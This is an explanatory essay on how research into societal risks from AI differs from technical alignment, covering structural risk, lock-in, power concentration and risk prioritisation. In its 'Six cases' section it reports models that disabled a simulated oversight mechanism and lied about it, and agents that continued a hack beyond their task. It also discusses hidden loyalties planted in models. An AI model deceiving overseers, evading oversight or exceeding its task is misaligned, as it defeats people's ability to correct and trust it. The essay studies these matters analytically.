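# Research on Future Societal Risks from AI and How It Differs from Technical Alignment

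## What research on future societal risks studies

Research on future societal risks from artificial intelligence (AI) examines how advanced AI could cause great harm through institutions, markets, politics and culture. It developed alongside technical alignment, the research on making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or operators intend. The two fields share people and concerns, but a country with perfectly aligned AI could still end up in serious trouble.

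Suppose a government hands its army, police and tax offices to AI systems that follow every order correctly and have no aims of their own. Before the change, an order to fire on a crowd had to pass through officers and soldiers, some of whom might refuse, and a minister who wanted to ruin an opponent needed clerks willing to do the paperwork. After it, the government no longer needs their cooperation. The central point comes from Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda written at the University of Oxford, which says that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of military personnel, historically one check on leaders.

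An engineer inspecting these systems would find no faults. The danger exists even under a decent ruler, because the next ruler inherits the same obedient army. The case is hypothetical, and Dafoe also listed ways AI could have the opposite effect, such as personal advisers that strengthen citizens against the state, or surveillance that makes officials more accountable. Which effect will be stronger is an open question that work on making the systems obey will not answer.

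### The basic terms

A societal risk is a risk of large harm that arises through institutions, markets, politics or culture, and not only through one system's faulty behaviour. This includes mixed cases, such as a market panic that can start with a bug in a trading program but spread for reasons the bug does not explain.

Alignment has broader and narrower meanings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The intentions can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AI army that obeys a dictator and acts against the society around it is misaligned under the broadest definition, but fully aligned if only the operator's intentions count. The narrow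 definition is more useful here because it separates getting a system to obey from settling whom it should obey.

Misuse is harm caused by people who deliberately use AI for harmful ends, such as a fraudster who clones a voice. Structural risk comes from how AI changes incentives and the balance of power between actors, and it can arise without anyone intending harm or any system malfunctioning. The example of the obedient army involves both. A ruler who turns the army on protesters is misusing it, but the risk is also structural because the ruler can now do this without anyone in a position to refuse.

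Lock-in is a state of affairs, good or bad, that is very hard to reverse once a society reaches it. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, covered both kinds, on the grounds that a benefit with a small immediate effect may matter a great deal if it lasts. It also listed particularly repressive and long-lived dictatorship as a catastrophe separate from human extinction and from humans losing control to AI.

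The term "systemic risk" also causes confusion because two important documents use it differently. Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They define systemic risks as those that result from wide deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and they give a section each to labour markets and human autonomy. In the European Union's AI Act, systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The risk of someone designing a pathogen with a chatbot's help could therefore count as systemic under the Act but as malicious use in Bengio and colleagues' report.

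### Where the field came from

In 2018, Dafoe proposed dividing the work between AI safety, which would deal with how people build AI, and AI governance, which would deal with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. Governance would include whether the builders have the incentives, time and training to build AI well. Dafoe split governance research into three clusters: the technical landscape (what is possible, and how soon), the politics of AI among firms, states and publics, and the "ideal governance" that people would choose if they could.

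The agenda also named four sources of catastrophe. Advanced surveillance, manipulation and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule robust. Sudden shifts in military power could cause a war between great powers, or a crisis could escalate faster than humans can manage. Superhuman systems could fail to share human values. Competition could also slowly erode values, as actors repeatedly face a steep trade-off between what they care about and what they must do to keep their wealth and power. Only the risk from superhuman systems requires misaligned AI, and Dafoe thought even that risk was more likely if laboratories and countries race, because safety work takes time.

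Economists call these externalities, because the harm falls largely on people who had no part in causing it, across borders and generations. Dafoe concluded that the right institutions are plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them. The agenda does not establish this strong claim. It is a long list of questions for readers who already gave priority to extreme stakes, and Dafoe said that its focus on extreme risks implied nothing about how probable they were.

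In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed looking further back in the chain of causes than analysts usually did when they sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Those two categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, where a person abused the tool or a system went wrong, and so on remedies aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines, limits on access and more careful engineers. A rough test for structural risk is whether changing one person's behaviour would remove the danger. If the problem is a malicious user, it largely would, but if the problem is structural, the level of risk would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

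Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly on mobilisation, and to mobilise completely or not at all. On one prominent reading this helped to turn defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war, although the trains ran exactly as their planners intended. For AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced influence in two directions:

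- AI can change the structure. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it possible to track hidden submarines and missiles, even a state with purely defensive motives would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The fighting itself might involve no AI at all.
- The structure can change AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators at first blamed brittle vision software. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

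The Uber crash is the best documented of the examples, but it shows how structural pressure made a product unsafe, and is little evidence of harm from AI that works. The nuclear case would be evidence of such harm, but it is conjecture, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that its plausibility remained to be seen. Historians still disagree about the railways. In 2019, structural risk was a good question with little evidence behind it, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe sensibly concluded that the field needed historians and social scientists, who study bad outcomes that nobody wanted.

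Nearly every harm has some incentive behind it, so the "structural" category is also vague if it covers only the risks where such causes are especially important, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out. Later classifications have the same problem. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and say that systemic risks can occur without any single AI system behaving badly. They also cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. The label is more useful as a prompt to look for incentives than as a way to sort risks.

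Holden Karnofsky came to these questions from the other side, after writing mostly about misaligned AI. Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, an essay on Karnofsky's blog, starts from a sceptical thought: perhaps AI will just speed up science and technology, so that people get the same future sooner and need no special preparation. Karnofsky disagreed but took a filter from it. An issue belongs on the list if the way people handle the arrival of AI could make the future durably and dramatically different. Five issues other than misalignment passed:

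- Power imbalances. If AI packs centuries of technical progress into months, a lead of a few months could leave one country or coalition with technology effectively centuries ahead of everyone else's.
- Early applications. It may matter for a long time whether early systems mostly help people find the truth or mostly manipulate them.
- New life forms. If someone can copy a digital mind a billion times and each copy has a vote, existing rules on voting stop making sense.
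- Persistent policies and norms. Attitudes to animals, for instance, may survive a technological explosion more or less as they were when it began.
- Speed. Societies may simply adapt badly to very rapid change.

Karnofsky still put misalignment first, for two reasons. Misaligned AI seemed likely by default, and if it defeated humanity, the other issues would stop mattering. Also, for several of those issues, Karnofsky could not name a goal that would hold up in a radically different world. The Cold Takes essay gives no confident answer, for example, about which digital minds should have rights or which applications should come first. This second reason reflects how little anyone knew and leaves open how large the risks are, so it weakens as research supplies better answers. Karnofsky wished that more thought were going into these areas.

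*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), a literature review, is the most systematic of the early overviews of the field. Clarke and Whittlestone looked for effects that could make a global catastrophe or human extinction more or less likely, lock in important features of the world, or otherwise change how good the world is from then on. They grouped these effects into five areas and looked for both benefits and harms in each. "Epistemics" in the table means how a society produces, spreads and judges information.

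| Area | A possible benefit | A possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Science | New energy technology lowers the risk of catastrophic climate change | Dangerous pathogens become easier to make, and regulation falls further behind |
| Cooperation | Translation tools and new kinds of commitment contract make agreement easier | Automated military decisions escalate a conflict by mistake |
| Power | Faster economic growth reduces poverty | A small group gains control and uses surveillance to keep it |
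| Epistemics | Early warning systems catch disease outbreaks sooner | Persuasion tools split the public into groups with no trusted sources in common |
| Values | Rivals avoid arms races and spend the resources on what they care about | AI systems with unintended goals take over decisions |

On values, Clarke and Whittlestone argue that competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice has. Japan's rulers, for example, largely did without firearms for over two centuries, but had to take them up again after 1853 to hold off Western powers. AI might reduce the influence of competition by helping rivals make promises they can keep, but it might also take the choice away from humans altogether. In one of the survey's scenarios, a society automates law enforcement with systems that have learned to minimise reported crime. Reported crime falls and people come to depend on the systems,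 which keep the figure down by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. This is an alignment failure in the strict sense, because the intended goal was to reduce actual crime, and competition and dependence make it hard to undo.

Clarke and Whittlestone also explain how AI could contribute to lock-in. A ruling group could use it to find and suppress opponents. The group could also build its aims into AI systems that would pursue them unchanged for a very long time, which human successors rarely do. Clarke and Whittlestone's survey consists mostly of arguments, with few measurements. The literature they drew on was also uneven, and they had particular trouble finding work on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way.

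### Who does the work, and how far ahead it looks

A handful of people, several of them at Oxford and Cambridge, wrote the early texts. The work has since spread more widely, as the contributor list of Bengio and colleagues shows. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped run the secretariat. Two of the writers came from Forethought, a nonprofit, and many more came from universities, including David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. Companies had a smaller role; Anthropic, for example, was among the industry reviewers. Outside researchers still depend on the companies, because developers hold much of the relevant information and have commercial reasons not to share it.

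Research on future risks covers very different time spans. Bengio and colleagues consider how AI capabilities may develop up to 2030, in scenarios ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration. Dafoe thought in decades and drew on a survey in which the median expert saw roughly a 10% chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within ten years, and a 25% chance within twenty, but warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable. Clarke and Whittlestone's "far future" starts about 100 years after the decision to develop or deploy a technology and has no end date.

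Researchers use different evidence depending on how far ahead they look. For the next few years, they can measure jobs or habits of thought and extend the trend a little. For later decades they use forecasts and models, and for anything that might last centuries, history and argument. These periods are connected because, through lock-in, a decision made this decade could still govern society much later. A government could install an obedient army within a few years, and its successors could keep it for generations. Even readers who give no special weight to distant generations have reason to care about that. The Global Priorities Institute, whose own interest lay partly in the very long term, held that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might be enough to justify the work.

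## Drawing the line between societal and technical questions

One way to tell the two fields apart is to ask whether a harm would remain if every AI system did what its operator intended. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and sets its tasks. A harm that would disappear is a technical problem that better alignment would solve, while one that would remain is a societal problem that requires changes to the institutions, rules or incentives around the system. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the reasoning behind this test: an AI that perfectly follows the organisation running it can still lead to bad outcomes when that organisation's goals conflict with other people's.

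### Six cases

A model that deceives its overseers is a technical problem. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted, which no operator wants. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a related incident outside the laboratory, a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The AI agents noted that the attack was outside their intended task and carried on. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, called this a misalignment incident.

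An obedient AI army still causes harm, because its operator ordered the repression. Mass job loss is a societal problem for the same reason, since the employer bought the system to do its employees' work and the system does it. Mass job loss is still mostly a forecast. In evidence up to late 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, though they found some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers. Better alignment could make both problems worse, because commanders and employers will rely more on a system that never goes wrong.

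Engineers could build an army of machines that refuse unlawful orders. This would be a technical remedy for a societal harm, but it would work only if someone decided which orders are unlawful and stopped the commander from retraining the machines. So the test identifies where a harm comes from, but not who can help address it.

Trading agents that crash a market are also mainly a societal problem. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, uses the 2010 "flash crash" as its example. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. The combination could have been dangerous even if each program had traded exactly as its owner wished. If a faulty program sets off the crash, that part of the problem is technical.

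The other two cases are both technical and societal. In the first, someone plants a hidden loyalty in a model, so that it serves that person while appearing to serve its users. The model does what that person intended but works against the organisation that deploys it, so whether it behaves as intended depends on whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether such tampering would work in practice. Engineers would have to find the loyalty, and institutions would have to decide who may alter a model during training and who checks on them.

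A chatbot that flatters its users can be a technical or a societal problem, depending on what its developer wanted. If the developer wanted sound advice but trained the chatbot on user ratings, and users rated flattery highly, the flattery is an alignment failure. If the developer wanted people to spend more time with the product, the flattery works as intended, and the harm it does is a societal problem. Critch and Russell tell a fictional story that falls between the two. An email assistant drafts replies, privately explains to the user why each is a good idea, and learns each time the user sends one. Users send more of the drafts that make them nervous about the other person, and after some years much of the population has become anxious and distrustful. The company never wanted this, but it had chosen to measure how much people used the assistant and not how they felt.

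### How the research differs

| | Technical alignment | Societal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of study | A model or group of models, and how developers train it | A market, profession, army or state that uses AI |
| Methods | Training experiments, tests for deception, inspection of a model's internal workings | History, economics, surveys, simulations, analysis of whole organisations |
| Evidence | Repeatable experiments on today's models, which may not carry over to later ones | Real events and trends, which are hard to attribute to AI, plus models and argument |
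| Who can act on it | Mostly developers | Governments, courts, employers, voters and developers |
| What counts as success | The system does what its operator intends, even in unfamiliar situations | Serious harm becomes less likely or easier to reverse, whoever runs the systems |

Two experiments show the difference. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers could change one thing, run the test again and see what the agent had really learned.

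The other, which Großmann takes from work by Ensign and colleagues, concerns software that tells police where to patrol. Officers record more crime in the places they visit, and the software uses those records to send even more officers there. This loop can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Inspecting the software alone would not reveal the fault, because it depends on what the police do with the output.

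Engineers in older industries have already faced this problem. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter that builds on safety researcher Nancy Leveson's work, treats safety as a property of the whole system. A hazard analysis therefore has to cover the model, its setting, the people affected, and the formal and informal institutions involved. This approach is probably the best existing way to connect the two columns of the table.

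It can be hard to establish that technical alignment work has succeeded. Großmann cites a proof that checking whether a system meets an alignment requirement for every possible input is NP-hard for simple networks, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in general. For the most flexible designs, no general method can exist. These are worst-case results, and particular systems may be easy to check, but the results suggest that technical researchers, like societal researchers, will mostly provide degrees of confidence rather than certainty.

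### Three ways of dividing the ground

Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but they describe these categories as "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". Deceptive models come under malfunctions and job losses under systemic risks, but hidden objectives come under malicious use, in the section on cyberattacks. Flattery is also under malicious use, in the section on manipulation, although a company can produce a flattering chatbot without malice. Neither the obedient army nor the market crash has its own section.

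Bengio and colleagues also divide loss of control into two types. In active loss of control, which they classify as a malfunction, AI systems undermine human oversight. In passive loss of control, which they partly cover under human autonomy, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they are no longer in control. This division closely follows the boundary test. The gaps in coverage partly reflect a choice of scope, since the 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and omits subjects the 2025 edition included, such as bias and privacy. A funder who used the 2026 contents page as a guide to societal risk would miss a good deal.

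Critch and Russell sort risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they meant it. They borrowed the method from safety engineers, who draw a tree of yes-or-no questions so that every possible failure ends up on some branch. The tree has six:

1. Nobody in particular is responsible, as in the flash crash.
2. The effect is bigger than the creators expected.
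3. The effect is worse than the creators expected.
4. The creators do not care about the harm.
5. Criminals use AI as a weapon.
6. States use AI as a weapon.

Critch and Russell admit that a scheme can cover every risk without being useful, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover them all. Their scheme is useful because it points to remedies. The email assistant starts in the third group, where better measurement might help. If the company learns of the harm and carries on because the product is profitable, the same software moves to the fourth group, where outside audits and legal duties are more relevant.

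The first group also contains their most ambitious story, the "production web". Companies adopt software that helps managers, then software that replaces them, and firms that keep humans in charge lose business to faster rivals. Automated mining, construction, transport and manufacturing firms increasingly trade with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. By the time people agree that these firms are using up land, water and air, everyone depends on them. Each adoption made sense to the company that made it. The story is fiction, and it requires owners, regulators and courts to fail for years, so it is better evidence that such a path is conceivable than that it is likely.

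Critch had drawn a related distinction in *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), a forum post about which research would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Alignment research usually considers one human and one AI system, and Critch wrote the post largely out of concern that progress on this case would not be enough once there are many humans and many systems with conflicting aims.

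In the post, Critch scores each research area for helpfulness and calls the scores entirely subjective. Teaching AI what a person prefers gets 1 out of 10, as does making AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, gets 7, and accountability gets 8. Critch scored reliability low because companies need it to sell products, so they will pay for it anyway. This is persuasive if companies release a product as soon as it is reliable enough, because better methods then mostly bring the release date forward. If they weigh reliability against cost and speed, better methods should also make the product safer, and 1 out of 10 looks too low.

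Critch also gave an 8 to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, despite listing it as a problem involving one human and one AI. So even by Critch's scoring, the number of humans and AIs involved is a poor guide to what is worth funding.

### Why the line is not sharp

The test depends on knowing what the operator intended, which people can easily infer backwards from the outcome. As Großmann points out, almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards, which would make every harm an alignment failure. Courts face the same difficulty in negligence cases and judge a decision by what people could have known at the time. Researchers can likewise write down the intention before looking at the outcome. For the flattering chatbot, that would mean finding out what the company told its engineers to maximise.

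Where the line falls also depends on whose intentions count. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) separates direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, with the goals of society at large. Under the social standard, perhaps all six cases count as misalignment, so the test would no longer distinguish among them. The social standard also involves political choices. Großmann discusses a proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, but somebody would have to design that process.

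Good behaviour in single systems does not automatically carry over to groups. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models that their developer had trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. Organisations of several such models met business goals better than single models but did worse on the ethical criteria. The result is suggestive, though Großmann concedes that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual models were perfectly aligned to begin with. The choice between calling it a technical failure and a societal one is partly a matter of preference.

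Scale causes a similar problem, because an engineer testing a single copy of a system cannot tell how many copies people will run. Critch calculated that if people perform some AI operation a million times, being just 55% sure that none of them ends in disaster requires about 99.99994% confidence in each. This treats the failures as independent, though copies of one model may well share the same flaw. Critch and Russell give the everyday example of a bot that persuades one person to spend lunch in Central Park, which does some good, while a million copies of it produce a terrible crowd.

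Even the risk from a deceptive model is partly societal. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for AI to escape human control: it has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them for that purpose, and people have deployed it where it can do damage. The third depends on how critical the setting is, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. Managers and officials decide these things, often under commercial pressure.

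The test works better on questions than on whole cases. "Why does this model lie?" and "Why did a power company give it the controls?" can both be about the same accident, but they need different researchers.

### When better alignment helps a dangerous operator

An obedient army becomes more dangerous as it becomes more reliable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a broader argument that some alignment methods may increase the danger from people who misuse AI. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean future AI that is better than humans at virtually every intellectual task. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

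1. An AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. An AGI with the wrong goals would probably try, because power is useful for almost any goal.
3. An AGI that does what its operators want would let them dominate everyone else.
4. Operators can carry out a long and complicated plan only with a system that reliably follows them, so catastrophic misuse requires some success at alignment.
5. Other things equal, then, better alignment makes a takeover by AI less likely and catastrophic misuse more likely.

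The second premise has attracted the most criticism. Some philosophers doubt that extreme power is much more useful than a moderate amount, given how hard it is to seize. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system could seize it easily, and that more resources always help with a goal that has no limit, such as maximising pleasure. Another objection is that training may produce a bundle of habits rather than the single-minded pursuit of one goal. They answer that an AGI would surely be able to plan, and that the habits could include seeking power. They claim only that the premise is credible, which seems fair.

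They also concede that the conclusion is not true by definition. If developers aligned an AGI with everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be no outsiders to exploit. They therefore argue from how the methods work in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its predictions to adjust the first. The procedure works whatever the raters prefer. The developers of a variant called constitutional AI, in which a model gives the feedback based on written principles, acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, has the same drawback, because a new owner can "correct" the system towards new goals.

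How much this matters depends on who has access. Anyone who can type to a chatbot can try to trick it, but retraining it or altering its internal workings requires deeper access. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, lets anyone do all three. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a small amount of retraining can remove a model's safety training.

The fourth premise is much stronger for an operator who controls a model's training than for people who only use the model. Criminals already misuse today's imperfectly aligned models, so some kinds of harm require only a little alignment, and further progress may add little to them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests even reduces misuse by ordinary users. But a dictator could not hand policing over to machines that sometimes ignore orders, so each gain in reliability would be useful.

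Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider several ways out:

- Developers could align systems with a much wider group than their owners. The difficulty is that whoever controls the system later can retrain it.
- They could aim for partial alignment, enough to prevent a takeover but too little for elaborate misuse. This might also produce the worst of both, a system that is still dangerous in itself and obedient enough for one catastrophic act.
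- They could build systems with limited goals, or systems that follow learned habits and do not plan.
- They could work on robustness, so that hostile prompts do not change a system's behaviour, and on AI control, which means containing systems that might be misaligned.
- Governments could slow races between developers, require independent risk assessments before deployment, settle who is liable for harm and make companies check who their customers are.

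They put most hope in the last of these, because such measures rarely reduce one danger by increasing the other. Open release of model weights is an exception, because it makes power less concentrated in a few companies but gives powerful tools to more people who might misuse them.

They acknowledge that the whole argument is speculative. It does not justify abandoning alignment, since the second premise leads to an outcome as bad as the third's. Its practical use is to prompt anyone who funds a new method to ask who else could apply it, and to what. The question already arises for present-day systems. Großmann cites a 2026 paper by Ball and Hackemann, who argue that alignment methods can also be used for censorship and manipulation.

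### Whether anyone uses the safety work

This trade-off assumes that developers will apply the methods researchers invent. A rival view is that institutions and incentives matter more, because they determine whether developers use those methods. Stephen Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), questions the safety community's focus on the technical problem, a focus Casper traces to a long-standing worry about rogue AI.

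The AI researcher David Krueger makes the economic case in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, using the idea of a "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is useless. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and profitable well before it becomes trustworthy, and companies then have a huge incentive to deploy it. Krueger imagines a developer who can earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, but the developer's own risk of dying is only one in a million. On this account, moderate progress in alignment could make the world more dangerous for a while, even if no operator means any harm.

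Bengio and colleagues describe a milder version of the same pressure. Safeguards such as restricting what a system may do, or keeping it away from critical infrastructure, take time and money, and deployers may cut them to keep up with competitors. Publishing a better safeguard does not remove that temptation, although a quicker and less expensive one would reduce it.

Companies' incentives are mixed, however, because they also fear bad publicity, lawsuits and strict regulation, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note. Institutions are also limited in what they can achieve alone. If an AGI were able and inclined to overpower humanity, courts and regulators would have to act before anyone released it, because they could not restrain it afterwards. They also could not require a safety method that nobody had invented.

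For this reason, Critch thinks technical researchers can do the most good by anticipating what the public will demand of AI over the next ten to thirty years and showing that developers can meet those demands. Governments seldom require what looks impossible. A company can credibly call a proposed rule unworkable if the technique it requires is ten years of research away, but much less easily once someone has published a working version.

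## Choosing which risks to study first

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) starts from a database of 1,725 AI risks that researchers compiled from 74 earlier classifications. Most of the entries fit into 24 groups, ranging from discrimination to new weapons. A funder with money for three projects has to leave out most of these risks, and its choice depends on what it accepts as a reason to study one.

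### Seven criteria and what they favour

Probability and severity are usually the first criteria, and the standard advice in risk management is to multiply them. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as an event that is certain to kill 1,000. Ranking by probability alone puts fraud near the top, because criminals already use AI for it, while ranking by severity alone puts engineered pandemics and great-power war there, even if the evidence for them is weak. Multiplying is a reasonable compromise, but the result is unreliable when the probability is a guess.

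Harms that look equally bad at first can differ in how permanent they are. A market crash and a dictatorship might do similar damage in their first year, but markets usually recover. One member of Saeri and colleagues' expert panel chose risks by how hard they would be to reverse. The panellist left out privacy breaches, which seemed very likely but fixable, and picked overreliance on AI because it would be extremely hard to reverse "once institutionalized". The panel as a whole rated overreliance 20th out of 24 risks for severity over the next five years.

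Neglect and tractability both affect how much an extra researcher could achieve. Neglect favours subjects that few people work on, since the easier discoveries may not have been made yet. Critch gave reliability research a low score for this reason, because companies will pay for it anyway. Another panellist picked loss of human agency partly because they expected the field to neglect it during the few years in which people could still prevent the worst outcomes. But a subject can also have few researchers because it doesn't matter or because nobody knows where to start, so neglect means little without some tractability. Low tractability is a reason to doubt a particular kind of research, not a reason to ignore the risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that a catastrophic risk that nobody can mitigate may call for something else, such as restricting deployment.

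Choosing risks that are easy to measure favours harms that occur as separate incidents. Banks can count frauds and find out within months whether a new check reduces losses, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how much influence citizens have over their government. Preferring measurable risks makes sense, because research without feedback can go wrong for years before anyone notices. But the first decent measure of a slow change may be more useful than another study of fraud.

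The last criterion is what an organisation is well placed to see or do. A financial regulator can demand trading records, and an AI company can study how customers use its models. A university may have access to neither, but it has no product to protect. This criterion is useful for dividing up work but not for deciding which risks matter most, because if every organisation studied only what it could see best, nobody would study the risks that are hard for everyone to see.

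### How organisations choose in practice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a societal resilience team that studies how people and organisations use advanced AI. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team gives priority to risks that current and near-term frontier systems make possible and that could cause serious harm. It also has to believe that it can feasibly track, monitor and mitigate the harm. It started with four:

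- Critical overreliance. People who run energy grids, supply chains or telephone networks could come to depend on AI for important decisions, so that its errors cause accidents or widespread failures.
- Emotional dependence. AI companions and other systems with human-like features could leave users, especially young people, open to manipulation and unhealthy attachment.
- Fraud and crime. Criminals already use AI to produce more convincing scams, faster and in greater numbers.
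- Financial instability. AI agents whose decisions affect one another could make markets more volatile and set off a crash or a shortage of cash.

All four start from systems that exist or nearly exist, and each has someone who could act on a finding, such as a grid operator, a bank or the police. The team also wants to monitor effects on the labour market, the information people receive, education, healthcare and justice. Power concentration is not among its priorities, perhaps because it is hard to track and because a team inside government would partly have to study its own employer.

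The list covers only the societal resilience team's part of AISI's work, and AISI does not intend it as a ranking of everything AI could do. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists five other domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (which covers chemical and biological risks), criminal misuse, autonomous systems and human influence. Across the institute, AISI looks for severe and widespread harm or threats to national security, for risks that the most advanced systems make particularly worse, and for solutions that a government-backed body is best placed to deliver. Bioweapons are missing from the team's list because colleagues already work on them, which matters when comparing the team with another organisation.

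In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an agenda for its in-house Anthropic Institute (Anthropic, 2026). Its four areas are economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in the wild, and AI-driven R&D. One question under economic diffusion is how people will become experts if AI takes over the junior work through which paralegals and analysts used to learn. Questions under threats and resilience include whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and whether an AI crisis would need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Researchers studying AI systems in the wild will ask what happens to people's beliefs when much of a population consults the same few models.

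The questions about AI-driven research concern an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities advance far faster than before. Anthropic wants to know how to measure the speed of AI research and how to run a "fire drill" that would test the decisions of lab leaders, boards and governments.

Anthropic says it chose these areas because it has access to information that outsiders lack. On its home page, the Institute promises to reveal ["what only a frontier lab can see"]. This reason is convincing for AI-driven research, because outsiders have little way to measure how much faster a laboratory now works. It is less convincing for jobs, because a company that sees a law firm's queries does not see what happens to a paralegal the firm lets go. Anthropic gives no probabilities or severity ratings to explain why it chose these four areas over others,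 and it also decides which findings about itself to publish.

Longtermists, who think that effects on distant generations matter a great deal, give the most weight to permanence. Karnofsky, for example, filters for effects that are durable and dramatic. This filter excludes most fraud, even if the losses are enormous, because societies recover from it. Repressive rule that nobody can overturn ranks higher. But permanence is the hardest of the seven criteria to check, so longtermist rankings rely most on the criterion with the least evidence. No one can observe, for instance, whether a regime will last 500 years.

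### What 272 experts said

A Delphi study surveys the same experts several times. Between rounds, the experts see one another's anonymized answers and reasons and can revise their own answers. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and held rounds in September, October and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 people. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only the ones they said they knew about.

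For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment and privacy. Three of the ten give an idea of it:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
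| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

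The study's severity score is a weighted average of the levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example: with 20% of the points on level 1, 30% on each of levels 2 and 3, 15% on level 4 and 5% on level 5, the score is 2.55. The experts went through the exercise twice. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do and add nothing specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest severity scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

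| Risk | Severity score, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
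| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI for either purpose, so it overlaps with "dangerous capabilities". "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

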